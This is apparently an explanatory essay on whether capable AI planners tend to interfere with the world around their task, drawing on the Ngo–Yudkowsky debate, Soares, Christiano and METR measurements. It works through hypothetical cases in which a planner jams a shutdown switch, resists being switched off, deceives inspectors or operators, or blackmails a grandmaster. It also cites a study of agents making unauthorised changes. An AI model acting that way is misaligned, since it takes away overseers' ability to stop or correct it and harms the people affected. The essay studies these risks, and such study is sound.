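# Whether a capable AI can pursue a goal without also changing the wider world to suit it

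## What the conjecture claims

AI alignment researchers have long worried about whether a very capable system can work hard on one task and leave the rest of the world alone. Some doubt it. They conjecture that a system able to design experiments for a purpose tends to notice and correct features of the world that conflict with that purpose. These can include an off switch, a small budget or a sceptical supervisor. If the conjecture is right, it is hard to make an AI good at research without also making it likely to interfere with the people around the research.

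An example from the online discussion of a 2021 dialogue between two alignment researchers, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates the worry. Suppose people ask an AI for a plan to build nanobots, machines of molecular size, and the plan needs ideas that nobody has had yet. To find them, the AI has to do something like planning, which includes choosing among possible steps, starting side projects and tracking which lines of thought are productive. It might reread a journal article to understand boron chemistry better, or it might seize more computers for the same purpose. Rereading is an internal action because it changes only what the system knows and does next, while seizing computers is external because it affects machines that belong to someone else. An AI that kept to internal actions would pose no danger while it worked, though its finished plan could still be a trap. Nobody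 knows how to build a powerful AI that reliably keeps to internal actions.

In the conjecture, "external" refers only to things outside the assigned task. It concerns changes a system makes to those things because the changes help the task succeed, which this report calls optimising the wider world. A laboratory robot that heats a flask as instructed acts on the outside world, but the heating is part of its task. Some cases are less clear, such as a long calculation that slows down other people's jobs on a shared cluster, but a system that bolts the laboratory door to help its task succeed is clearly optimising the wider world.

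### Agents, goals and world models

An agent is a system that selects actions for their expected effects. To do this, it needs a world model, an internal representation of how the world works and responds to actions. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses "agentic planning" to mean making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. Carlsmith treats "strategic awareness" as a separate property, which a system has when its models represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people. A chess program, for example, plans very well but lacks strategic awareness because its world model covers only the chessboard.

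"Goal-directed" is a looser term than "agent". It describes anything that tends to bring about a particular outcome from many starting points and despite obstacles. A thermostat is weakly goal-directed because it brings a room back to twenty degrees from a range of temperatures, but it is not an agent because it doesn't predict the effects of its actions.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different final goals give an agent reasons to pursue the same intermediate aims. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists the usual ones: improving itself, preserving itself and its goals, and acquiring more resources. It also notes exceptions, since an agent may gain by changing its goals when others react to what those goals are. For example, it might change them so that it always honours contracts, which would make others willing to deal with it.

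Instrumental convergence is a claim about which steps an agent has an incentive to take, and the conjecture goes further by claiming that an experimenter will take them. Carlsmith's central hypothesis is that suitably strategic agents will by default have instrumental incentives to gain and maintain power, but his argument needs further premises to conclude that any system will actually seek power. The conjecture holds that a system competent enough to design the experiment will also find the obstacle and deal with it.

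### A planner, two hypotheses and a switch

A worked example shows where the incentive comes from. A laboratory planner has to decide between two hypotheses, say two mechanisms by which a catalyst might work, and it starts out holding them equally likely. It can run one test, and its score is the information that it expects to gain. The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy. For two hypotheses with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, in bits, it is

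$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which equals 1 when the two are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. The expected information gain of a test is the expected fall in entropy:

$$\text{gain} = H(\text{before}) - \sum_r P(r)\,H(\text{after result } r)$$

If a planner considers two hypotheses equally likely, a test that gives the right answer 90% of the time, whichever is true, will leave it 90% confident in one of them. This reduces its uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, so the test yields 0.531 bits of information. A test that is right 60% of the time leaves 0.971 bits of uncertainty and yields only 0.029. The planner picks the first test because it yields about eighteen times as much information. On this account, designing experiments means doing the same calculation for many candidate tests.

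Suppose there is also a 40% chance that a person switches the apparatus off before the result comes in, whichever hypothesis is true. Because the switch-off is independent of the hypotheses, the planner learns nothing about the catalyst from an interrupted run. (If the person tended to intervene only when one particular hypothesis held, the interruption would itself be evidence.) The better test now yields 0.6 × 0.531 = 0.319 bits. Preventing the switch-off would restore the full 0.531 bits, so prevention is worth 0.212 bits to the planner, even though nobody asked for it. That is about seven times what the weaker test is worth.

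This planner has nothing resembling a drive to survive. Its score depends only on two hypotheses about a catalyst, and the value of keeping the apparatus on comes entirely from the multiplication by 0.6. An observer might not notice anything odd at first. The person would have to interrupt the better test about 94.5% of the time before an uninterrupted run of the weaker one overtook it, so while the planner can choose only between tests, the switch does not affect its choice. The 0.212 bits start to affect its choice when it can also jam the switch.

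The figure is also something like an upper limit on the benefit of interfering, because interference should be compared with the best harmless alternative. If the planner can ask the person to leave the apparatus on, and asking cuts the risk from 40% to 5%, the test yields 0.504 bits and jamming the switch adds only 0.027 bits. Much interference might become unnecessary if systems had an easy way to ask.

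### The four conditions

Leave asking aside again, and suppose that the designers charge the planner 0.05 bits for any step beyond the test itself, to cover time and wear. Jamming the switch then scores 0.531 − 0.05 = 0.481, against 0.319 for leaving it alone, and the planner jams it. That result depends on four features of the set-up:

- The planner represents the obstacle. Its world model includes the switch and the 40% chance that someone uses it.
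- It can act on the obstacle, since jamming is among its available actions.
- Its score rewards removing the obstacle.
- It finds the gain larger than the cost.

Take away any one of them, keep the other three, and the interference stops. The scores below are the planner's own estimates, in bits.

| Planner | Leaves the switch alone | Jams the switch | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four conditions hold | 0.319 | 0.481 | Jams it |
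| World model lacks the switch | 0.531 | 0.481 | Leaves it |
| No action reaches the switch | 0.319 | not available | Leaves it |
| Score ignores the chance of a switch-off | 0.531 | 0.481 | Leaves it |
| Jamming costs 0.3 bits | 0.319 | 0.231 | Leaves it |

Each of these removals has a drawback. A planner whose world model lacks the switch overestimates how well its plans will do. It predicts 0.531 bits per run and gets 0.319 on average. It also may not stay ignorant of the switch, because four runs in ten stop for no reason it can explain, and a system that learns from its own data will tend to build a model of whatever stops them.

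Cutting the planner off from the switch is hard because the planner can act through people. A planner that only prints instructions for a technician can print one to lock the cover over the switch during the run. If the technician will comply, the planner already has a way to block access to the switch.

A designer has the most freedom in choosing how to score outcomes. The post *Consequentialism & corrigibility* separates preferences over future states of the world from all other preferences. A planner scored on how little uncertainty remains at the end of the day has a preference over a future state, so it values any route to that state, including one that involves interfering with the switch. The altered score in the table removes this incentive by valuing each test as if no one would interrupt it. Thornley (2025) develops a more general version of this approach in *Shutdownable Agents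 through POST-Agency*. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, and proves that, together with some other conditions, this yields an agent that maximises expected utility while ignoring how probable each length is. A switch-off shortens the course of events, and preventing it only shifts probability from short courses to long ones. Such an agent therefore gains nothing from prevention, and is worse off if prevention requires any sacrifice. The proof concerns agents that already have these preferences, and whether training can reliably produce them is an empirical question.

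A crude version of this fix can rank an unreliable test above a sound one. Suppose the score ignores every interruption, including breakdowns, and one candidate test is right in 99% of the runs it finishes but finishes only one run in a hundred. Its real yield is about 0.009 bits, but its score would be 0.919, higher than the sound test's 0.531. The designer therefore has to specify that the score should ignore interruptions by people but count breakdowns such as a cracked flask, and the planner's world model has to distinguish the two.

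The remaining factor is the penalty for jamming the switch. In the example, a penalty above 0.212 bits is enough, but the threshold depends on how many tests rely on the switch. If a thousand such tests depend on the same apparatus, each with its own 40% risk, jamming the switch once is worth 212 bits, and a single penalty of 0.3 bits is too small to deter it. A penalty that works on a small job can therefore fail on a large one, even if the system itself has not changed.

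The four conditions guarantee interference only in a planner that compares all its options, as this one does. A real system may never consider the switch, in which case it won't find a net gain from it even if there is one.

### Necessary, likely or merely possible

People who argue about the conjecture often have claims of different strength in mind. The strongest version says that anything able to design experiments for a purpose must, as a matter of logic, also interfere with whatever stands in the way. This is false, since four of the five planners in the table choose the same good test and leave the switch alone. Everitt and colleagues also report the view of Eric Drexler, a researcher who argues that a superhumanly intelligent system need not be a goal-pursuing agent. He envisions AI tools taking over more and more of the work of AI research, until the process as a whole is superhuman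 even though no part of it is an agent. Everitt and colleagues contrast this with a worry from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Gwern that the incentives to give a specialised tool more general abilities will prove too strong. They add that a system of tools might acquire the properties of an agent even if every component is specialised. These are serious objections to Drexler's forecast, but they don't show that interference is logically necessary.

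The weakest version of the conjecture is that some system, in some circumstances, will interfere. The top row of the table establishes this in theory, and hardly anyone disputes it, but knowing only that interference is possible is of little use to a developer.

The version worth arguing about lies between these, and holds that ordinary training, with no special precautions, will strongly tend to produce systems that meet all four conditions once they are capable enough. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (Raemon, 2022) gives the best-known short case for it, in a partly fictionalised conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth's argument starts from a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Nearly all of them fail. Most of those that would work involve choosing steps for their consequences and acquiring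 resources, because that is a simple and effective way to get almost anything done. Most ways of acquiring resources are bad for people, since what people value takes much longer to describe than effective resource-gathering does. The argument also applies to an AI that only answers questions, because it has to choose from the same list when someone asks it for a plan that is likely to work. On Wentworth's view, the danger therefore lies in the search for such a plan, even if no agent carries it out.

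Ngo replied in the comments that the same argument could be made with other tasks in place of curing cancer, such as "win a chess game against a grandmaster", "solve the Riemann hypothesis" (a famous open problem in mathematics) or "take over the galaxy". It plainly fails for chess, which programs win without acquiring anything. The argument therefore needs a further premise about where the danger begins on the scale from winning at chess to taking over the galaxy, and Wentworth does not provide one. Ngo grants that highly agentic systems would do all these tasks better, but he claims that less agentic systems could still do them very well, so selecting for good performance need not produce highly agentic ones. Evolution selected humans strongly for agency and only weakly for abstract thought, so Ngo would be surprised if machines could not beat people at many intellectual tasks while being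 much less agentic.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered that a person ordered to win at chess would buy a copy of a strong chess program instead of studying the game, and would gather resources if the target were harder. He proposed asking whether it is easier for the system to solve the problem directly, with safe methods and what it already has, or to get power first. This is the comparison of gain and cost from the planner example, and it explains why chess programs don't gather resources. They have no model of anything beyond the board and no moves that reach outside it. Another commenter, DaemonicSigil, guessed that whether an AI can do a task safely depends mostly on how easy the task is and how isolated it is from the real world. That fits the four conditions well. Isolation removes the obstacle from the world model and removes the means to act on it, and an easy task leaves little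 to gain from interfering. Experimental science is hard and requires acting in the world, so it is a worse candidate for safety than the Riemann hypothesis even if both are equally difficult. DaemonicSigil's guess still doesn't locate the threshold. Ngo asked why danger should not begin with tasks half as tricky, or ten times as tricky, and nobody in the exchange had a principled answer.

What training rewards may provide a better argument for the tendency. *Foom & Doom 2* discusses why an AI would produce a given word as part of a skilful plan. For a language model, the post attributes 99% of the explanation to the fact that a human would produce the word in similar circumstances. For a hypothetical AI built more like a brain, it attributes 99% to the word's place in an explicit plan that the AI is set on carrying out. Pure imitation mostly fails the scoring condition because it rewards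 resemblance to what people write, so a pure imitator would jam switches about as often as people do. But developers also train language models on outcomes, such as whether a program ran or a test finished, and the more they do this, the more training rewards removing whatever prevents the outcome. Making models commercially useful also helps meet two more conditions, because broad training data fills the world model with people and their switches, and access to tools supplies the means to interfere. Only the disadvantages of interfering would then hold the AI back. This argument requires no claim about the space of all possible plans, and one can check its premises for each system.

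The strong tendency is the version that matters for controlling powerful agents, because it determines whether a developer who takes no special precautions should expect a system that interferes. Refuting the necessity claim shows only that safe designs exist, which is little help to a developer whose usual methods produce other designs.

The tendency also need not be strong to cause trouble. Carlsmith's argument requires only that some deployed systems seek power in unintended and damaging ways in some situations. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of interfering in each task has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a thousand independent tasks. If it can only jam a laboratory switch, people can fix the switch and record the failure. If it can prevent people from ever switching it off, they may have no chance to correct it afterwards, so even a rate of one in a thousand is far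 too high.

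## A planner asked for a hard chemistry result

One precaution against interference is to let an AI system only print plans. For example, a chemist asks how to build a certain molecular machine, the system prints a procedure, and people decide whether to follow it. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks this precaution achieves very little, because the danger comes mainly from how hard the task is. He thinks a system that can find a working plan for something that hard is dangerous no matter who carries out the plan.

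Yudkowsky defended this view in September 2021 in a written debate with Richard Ngo. The debate took place on a chat server that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, had set up for such disagreements. His colleague Nate Soares moderated. Yudkowsky tailored his answers to Ngo's questions and asked readers not to present any one of them as his main argument.

Yudkowsky uses the molecular machines to illustrate a level of power. He expects that once one developer can build a dangerously capable AI, others will be able to within three months to two years, and he concludes that the first developer has to use its system to stop them. His usual example is a swarm of self-copying machines that melts the world's graphics processors. He doesn't propose building it, but he thinks any plan that would work needs about that much power. He considers having an AI engineer such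 machines lethally dangerous, though less so than having it write AI code or model human psychology in detail. Even readers who reject his forecast may want to know what a system needs in order to do chemistry that people can't.

### From theorems to experiments

Ngo started with mathematics. He thought an AI could become far better than people at proving theorems without having any goals about the real world. Yudkowsky did not rule this out. He thought a theorem prover might work using a huge stock of shallow patterns and a search procedure built around them. If a machine-checkable proof were enough to save the world, he would switch to that research at once.

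Science worried Yudkowsky more because people have to understand and judge a scientific answer, whereas a computer can check a formal proof. A scientific system also has to model the real world to form hypotheses about it. Most ways of doing science also require the system to think up experiments. Yudkowsky described this as planning, a search for a set-up whose consequences will distinguish between the hypotheses. The catalyst planner did this when it compared its two tests. It picked an action for its effect on an instrument reading, and that skill isn't limited to instruments.

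Ngo answered that contact with the world comes in degrees. A system that reads a file of results from a particle collider has much less of it than one that steers a body around a room. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI that only analysed data it had no part in collecting would be safer than one that ran experiments, though perhaps more dangerous than one that only did pure mathematics. But he thought the amount of contact mattered less than the abilities behind it. Asking people in the sixteenth century for a single mRNA vaccine is not much easier than asking them for millions of doses, because nearly all the difficulty is in being able to make one.

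Ngo thought a system could have a limited ability to reason about causes, depending on its training. He imagined an agent trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days. It might be excellent at those but lose track of what it was doing after a week or a month, because nobody had trained it to work for that long. Yudkowsky considered such limits a sensible tactic but did not trust them to hold. He recalled a language model whose developers trained it on stretches of roughly 380 tokens (fragments of words) and found that it could handle about 4,000.

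### What Yudkowsky means by consequentialism

In ethics, consequentialism is the view that an act is right or wrong because of its consequences. Yudkowsky uses the word for a kind of process. He describes it as a search for inputs which, once the world has acted on them, give a result with a high score. If $a$ is a possible action or plan, $f(a)$ is what happens when someone carries it out, and $U$ is the score of that outcome, the search looks for

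$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,U(f(a))\,]$$

that is, the plan with the highest expected score. The formula contains no feelings, no self and no commitment to any particular machinery. Real creatures only approximate it. Put a person in one environment and they get food, put them in another and they get food again, so something in them must be finding the movements that end in food.

Ngo tried to locate this search in a cat's brain. The visual cortex seems only to recognise mice, so he suggested that the search perhaps happens between there and the motor cortex. Yudkowsky thought this was roughly the right region but a risky way to look. Much of a cat's skill at catching mice comes from earlier failures, each of which slightly adjusted many parts of its brain. Someone who inspected the brain one neuron at a time could therefore find no search, even though the cat can still catch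 the mouse.

Yudkowsky suggests imagining a faulty time machine that has no beliefs or desires and emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips. If killing its programmers would lead to more paperclips, its outputs will tend to kill them. He concludes that "the danger is in the territory itself", meaning that the usefulness of killing the programmers is a fact about the world that any sufficiently good search could find.

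The time machine shows that a machine could be dangerous without human-like drives. It is less useful for predicting what a particular planner will do, because it is defined to meet all four conditions for interference. It takes every obstacle into account, it can produce any output, and no drawback outside its score affects its choice. Yudkowsky accepts that any AI would be far weaker than this, but he claims that a very capable one would at least find the strategies that people can think of. Much of his disagreement with Ngo is about how early in the development of AI that becomes true.

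### Plans that somebody else carries out

Ngo then proposed a system that writes plans for people to review. Yudkowsky asked how it would choose which plans to show them. If its developers had trained it to win approval, it would search for plans that make people press the approve button, and a misleading plan might do this as well as a good one. Even if the developers avoided this problem and the system chose the plans most likely to work, each plan would still be a series of steps toward a particular outcome, and the actions of the people following it would be among those steps. If the system designs a strand of DNA, having a technician email the sequence to a laboratory is not obviously safer than letting the system send it.

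Ngo proposed a system that plans without pursuing the goal itself. It takes a description of some situation, usually not the one it is in, and returns a plan that would reach the goal there. Yudkowsky agreed that this design was coherent and probably somewhat safer. He doubted that ordinary training would produce it, since training a system on hypothetical problems need not make it concerned only with hypothetical problems. He also pointed out that someone could enter the real world as the hypothetical one, and that this single line of code would turn the planner into the system everyone was worried about.

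This last point treats two kinds of interference as one. The system might word a plan to frighten or flatter its readers into following it, or the plan itself might tell the chemist to mislead a safety inspector. Ngo's design removes the incentive for the first. If the system's score depends only on whether a competent laboratory would get the molecule by following the procedure, frightening the laboratory into following it doesn't raise the score, even when the system is given a description of the real world. But if misleading the inspector makes the procedure more likely to work, the plan with the best score will include it.

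Ngo wondered whether training could get a system to spend 99% of its time on the chemistry and 1% on manipulating whoever would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky thought that 1% was far too much. To be safe, he argued, a system able to design molecular machines would have to spend so little thought on killing its operators that it never finished the thought. Ngo also suggested training the system to give only short, high-level plans. Yudkowsky replied that he could write a very safe program that did this by printing an instruction to go and save the world. In his view, the danger depends on how hard the system has to work to find the plan, and the length of its output is a poor guide to that.

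Soares put the point more carefully in notes written after the second day. His example is a plan for founding a company that succeeds almost every time anybody follows it, whatever competitors do. To be that reliable, the plan has to contain ways of spotting trouble and correcting course, perhaps including very good methods for finding a rival's psychological weak points. It is alarming even if it came from something that nobody would call an agent. Soares stressed that none of this determines which goal the plan serves, and the worry is that it could be almost any goal.

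When Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, summarised the debate for his newsletter that November, he agreed that high-impact plans need this kind of reasoning and that people will build systems that produce them. But he was more optimistic than Yudkowsky. He argued that a printed plan can cause a catastrophe only if the people following it don't notice where it leads, so printing plans raises the level of intelligence at which things go wrong, and may raise it far enough for people to get what they need first. Yudkowsky disagreed. He thought a plan powerful enough to matter when people carry it out is about as dangerous as one the machine executes, and a plan too weak to have large effects is useless. He also pressed for concrete detail. A design for molecular machinery could run to megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms, and no human could check what all of those instructions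 were for.

In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, the post with John Wentworth's list of all possible plans for curing cancer, Raymond Arnold (who posts as Raemon) imagines a careful but over-optimistic researcher who promises to read each plan and throw out the harmful ones. This researcher may not be able to tell which plans are harmful, and may have to read a great many before finding a good one. Wentworth suspects that people picture asking for a hundred plans and finding about half of them reasonable. Arnold adds that training the system to print only reasonable-looking plans might make matters worse, because it could favour plans whose harm is hard to see.

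Some invented numbers show how much depends on the mix of plans. Suppose a reviewer approves every harmless plan and catches 95% of the harmful ones. If half of the working plans are harmless, about 5% of the approved plans are harmful:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.05}{0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5} \approx 0.05$$

If only one working plan in a hundred is harmless, the same reviewer approves a set in which 83% are harmful:

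$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.05}{0.99 \times 0.05 + 0.01} \approx 0.83$$

So a good reviewer is enough if the optimist is right and nearly useless if Wentworth is. But Wentworth reaches his conclusion by counting possible plans, and no real system picks evenly from all the plans that would work. A model trained on human writing leans heavily towards procedures like those chemists publish, very few of which involve misleading inspectors. This protection is weakest when the chemistry is new, because there may be nothing published to imitate for the decisive steps.

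### A chess plan that involves blackmail

Ngo had objected that the same argument would make it dangerous to ask for a win at chess. One commenter on Arnold's post tried to show that it would. A full list of moves for every position is too long to write down, so the best chess plan is to make one move, look at the board and ask the system again. But a system looking for the plan most likely to work would also account for the risk that its player might fall ill or get overconfident. It might therefore tell the player to begin by asking the grandmaster about his recent trip to Madrid. The grandmaster would realise that his opponent knows about an affair, and would lose on purpose.

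Ngo stood by his claim that less agentic systems can do such tasks very well. Chess programs, for example, beat every human without blackmailing anyone. The gap between doing a task "very well" and "as well as possible" limits how much a system can gain by interfering with the wider world. If a chess program's ordinary moves win 99% of games, blackmail can add at most one percentage point. If a system's harmless methods for making a molecule work 5% of the time, interference could add up to 95 percentage points. In general, when the best harmless method succeeds with probability $p$, interference can raise the chance of success by at most $1-p$. This seems to me a better reason to link danger to difficulty than the count of possible plans, because it doesn't depend on what most plans are like.

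It also makes difficulty depend on the system. A molecule that is nearly impossible for people may be routine for a machine that is unusually good at chemistry, in which case $p$ is high. In the comments, Ngo said he was trying to work out how agentic the *first* AI able to do a given task would be. He did not expect the first systems to do groundbreaking science to be narrow by present standards. He hoped only that, compared with people, they would be much better at science than at taking over the world.

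Yudkowsky's objection to this hope is that skills are hard to separate. One could in principle build a system that can drive only red cars, he argues, but the first red-car driver that training finds will almost certainly be able to drive blue cars too. Ngo proposed measuring the overlap by asking how much extra reward a system that designs molecular machines would get from learning to model people, compared with getting better at design. Yudkowsky answered that evolution rewarded chipping flint and outwitting rivals, not building nuclear power stations, yet the resulting brains could do that too. Ngo thought this depended on a peculiarity of human evolution. Very little knowledge passes through the genes, so each generation has to learn nearly everything afresh, which favours general learners, whereas engineers can copy what a neural network knows directly into the next version.

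They came closest to testing this when they discussed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes proteins fold into. Ngo asked what separates that problem from designing molecular machines that assemble themselves into a computer. Yudkowsky thought the question might be central. If designing the machines posed no new kind of challenge, a later version of AlphaFold could do it about as safely as the existing one. He did not expect this, but he listed as one of the more plausible miracles a specialised designer that never learns enough to notice the people around it. So even on his account, the danger depends partly on whether the hard part requires general learning, and neither of them could say at what point between protein folding and molecular machines that requirement begins.

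### Soares on long tasks and wanting

By 2023 many people had noticed that language models did not seem to want very much, and some asked when those who had predicted ambitious agents would change their minds. Soares replied that this was the same fact as the models being bad at long tasks, such as large, original engineering projects.

He first defines "wanting" by what a system does. Nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples, but if a blender filled with oranges spat them out, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to talk about its goals, whatever was going on inside it. Wanting in this sense means being goal-directed, and it comes in degrees. A chess program wants checkmate because it gets there however its opponent plays.

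The argument then runs as follows:

1. A long task takes place in a world too large and surprising for anyone to foresee everything that will go wrong.
2. A system that wanders off to a new target after each setback will not finish. One that finishes reliably has to notice the obstacle, understand it, get past it and turn back towards the same target.
3. Turning back towards a target in this way is wanting in the behavioural sense, so the better a system gets at long tasks, the more it will behave as if it wants things.
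4. The target need not be the one that its developers had in mind. Evolution shaped people to have many descendants, and people went on to invent birth control.
5. Once developers have trained a general remover of obstacles, a person who tries to shut it down is one more obstacle.

Soares gives a further reason for the first two steps that applies directly to chemistry. Suppose a research programme has twenty experiments in sequence, each with four possible results. A complete plan would need to cover about 1.1 trillion sequences of results ($4^{20}$) and specify how a chemist should revise their theories in each, which is more than anyone could write down. A practical plan is to run one experiment and then think about what happened, so the thinking has to continue during the work. This makes a system that only prints plans less appealing, because in experimental chemistry people would have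 to consult it after every result for months.

The first three steps are close to true by definition, as Soares more or less admits. The fifth introduces the conjecture and needs more support. A system can work around a cracked flask and still stop when its operator tells it to, if its goal is to make the molecule unless someone calls the work off. In his notes on the 2021 debate, Soares explained why he finds such a system awkward to build. He compares an effective plan to a laser beam, whose parts all push the same way. Such a plan never includes trading five oranges for two apples and then two apples for four oranges, because that would lose an orange. To hit a distant target, the beam has to refocus when it meets fog and change direction when it meets a mirror. A person who shuts the system down acts like the fog, and one who changes its goal acts like the mirror. Developers want a beam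 that corrects for every disturbance except these. Soares thinks people could build one if they really understood what they were doing, but that ordinary training won't produce the exception on its own.

Soares makes a related argument about deception. Developers may train an AI to avoid deceptive thoughts and find that it passes all their tests, but misleading the operators could still help it with something it is trying to do. A good general reasoner is good at finding helpful facts of every kind, and it finds them by combining methods that are innocent individually, such as looking at a problem from a different angle. Some new combination may therefore lead it to the benefits of deception by a route that the training never covered. Developers cannot just train it to stop combining methods, because that would severely damage its reasoning. Soares concludes that they must either make sure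 deception would not help the AI or understand its thinking well enough to ensure that it never uses the fact that deception would help. He considers the second much harder than the laboratories seem to believe.

The argument applies to more than deception. Replacing "misleading the operators" with "jamming the switch" makes it an argument for the conjecture. However, it relies on an invented story, and no experiment supports it. It is weakest where honesty works nearly as well, such as when the planner can ask the technician to leave the apparatus on.

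### Pursuing whatever the prompt asks for

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to develop the training of AI systems on human feedback, also expects more powerful systems to behave more as if they want things, but he thought that Soares had overstated the link. A system might be very good at saying which action would produce the most of some quantity X. If it gives equally good advice when asked about Y instead, it is skilled at connecting actions with their consequences, and there is no sign that it wanted X. Soares's definition is about persistence within a task, but the usual arguments that an AI will undermine its operators' tests need persistence *across* tasks, with a target that stays the same when the instructions change. Christiano complained that most of the force of the argument came from conflating these two meanings.

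He also thought that Soares should already have been changing his mind at least a little, because models were getting better at increasingly long tasks, and each new model was a chance to see whether wants came with that ability. He asked for an example of a task that no AI would manage before it wanted things. He suspected that task length was the wrong thing to watch, because a system that gets high reward in a wide variety of settings is likely to want reward, or something that regularly accompanied reward in training. If so, a system might acquire troublesome wants from many short tasks just as well as from a few long ones.

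A defender of Soares answered that a model which pursues whatever its prompt names does want things, and that whether people can see and control what it wants is a separate question. This concession makes step four much weaker if a user can change the target by typing a new sentence. Another commenter added that people wrote the programs that turned the language models of the time into agents, and could read the models' intermediate aims in plain text. Both agreed that heavy reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward for its results, might make the aims harder to read, and developers have since used a great deal of it.

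One reader responded to the disagreement with a forecast that AIs would do long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, without general, cross-situational goal-directedness. He expected most of their apparent agency to come from surrounding software that prompts the model to plan, criticise and carry on. He gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 an AI could write novels that win at least half of blind comparisons with a random novel from a typical American bookshop. If that happened, he was 85% confident that systems about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Somebody objected that the disagreement was almost entirely about what was "tool-like", and that nobody knew how to measure this. The forecaster suggested polling researchers.

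Measurements of long tasks have improved since then. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs, and the model may work much faster. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, though a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, over 270 times GPT-4's, and warns that METR's current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

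I think the general part of the forecast has held up well so far. A model with a time horizon of many hours still works on whatever task its user gives it. It can repair a database in one session and draft a grant application in the next, and nobody has to persuade it to drop the first task. A time horizon measures success at tasks, so it can't rule out that a model also has lasting aims of its own, but the model succeeds at what it is prompted to do. The horizons don't test the bet on novels, since METR's tasks are mostly software work.

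Soares could fairly answthat sixteen hours is only two working days, and that he was writing about projects that take months or years, as a hard chemistry programme would. Ngo's imagined agent, which works well for days but is lost after a month, roughly matches what METR can currently confirm. The speed of the increase favours Yudkowsky's suspicion that such limits shift after developers first find them.

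The forecast doesn't fully settle the conjecture, though, because the catalyst planner jammed the switch even though it had no goal that outlasted its experiment. An agent that has to finish a synthesis by Friday can treat a locked cupboard or a slow supervisor as an obstacle until then, even if neither matters to its goals afterwards. Christiano's reply is a good answer to the fear of a machine with its own long-term agenda, but it doesn't address this kind of interference, and agents have already taken out-of-scope actions while working on tasks that people gave them. A user who can set the target by prompt can also tell the agent to leave the cupboard locked. How safe the agent is then depends on what it does when it can't finish by Friday without opening the cupboard.

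## A small task: copying one strawberry

A user who can choose an agent's goal can also choose a small one. Yudkowsky argues that an agent given a modest task can still have a reason to affect things outside it. He explained why to the podcaster Sam Harris, using the example of copying one strawberry, in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018).

In Yudkowsky's example, an AI has to make two strawberries that match cell for cell, though not molecule for molecule, and put them on a plate. This is clearly physically possible, but the AI would have to invent new biotechnology to do it. The task raises no deep moral question, but Yudkowsky thinks that getting an AI to do it without destroying everything else is 90% of the work of alignment, if not 99%. A very capable system might find it convenient to build other AIs to help, to prevent people from shutting it down, or to put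 giant fortresses around the strawberries.

People often add that the AI must do nothing else. Taken literally, this is impossible, because the atoms for the second strawberry have to come from somewhere. A more sensible version is that people put the materials in a room, or a football stadium if necessary, and the AI makes the copy without any large effect on the world outside.

### Why a fortress might pay

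Suppose the designers score success as 1 and failure as 0, so that a plan's expected score is its probability of success. If a careful plan works with probability 0.99 and guarding the plate raises this to 0.999, guarding adds 0.009 to the expected score. A system that maximises its expected score will guard the plate even for this tiny gain, unless guarding carries a penalty. A second layer of guards might raise the probability to 0.9999, and a third to 0.99999. The score can never exceed 1, but another precaution may always bring it slightly closer.

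The modest goal does help in one respect. All the precautions together can add at most 0.01, so a small penalty can discourage them. If each layer carries a penalty of 0.001, the system builds the first and stops, because the second adds only 0.0009. A system that scored a point for every strawberry it made would have no such limit, and could easily gain more from seizing a field than it lost to the penalty. The difficulty is deciding what to penalize. The designers can penalize guards, but an inventive system may find a precaution that they never thought of. The figure of 0.99 is also optimistic for a technology that nobody has invented, and a lower figure would leave the system more to gain from interfering.

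### Ngo on small-scale goals

Ngo doubts that training would give a system a goal of this form. Suppose developers reward a system for solving mathematics problems, and it never has the chance to seize more computers during training. It might learn what Ngo calls a large-scale goal, to solve problems by any means, or a small-scale goal, to solve them by thinking about them. Both goals earn the same reward in training, so the reward alone doesn't determine which one the system learns.

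People have many small-scale goals. Someone who wants a coffee could order ten to raise the chance of getting one by a percentage point. Most people wouldn't do this even if money were no concern, because they want a coffee and have never thought of maximising their chance of getting one. If Ngo had to bring about world peace to put a cup on a table, he would forget about the cup. A system with a similarly small-scale goal of copying a strawberry would not build the fortress, because its goal would not extend to such methods.

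One reader objected that evolution never trained people to launch rockets, yet they do. Another thought that the two mathematics systems might have the same goal and differ only in how agentic they were. Ngo also gave reasons to expect goals to grow in scale. People evolved in small groups, yet some now try to change the whole world. Developers will also want AIs for jobs such as running a company, which require attention to consequences years away. He was unsure which kind of goal training would produce by default, but he thought small-scale goals were more natural for a task like managing one particular factory.

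*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A program compared every change an agent made with the changes the user had authorised. The agents made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of runs. Ambiguous requests caused much of this. For example, when two emails fitted the user's description, an agent might forward one without asking, although it was instructed to ask. On unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of the successful runs included an unauthorised change.

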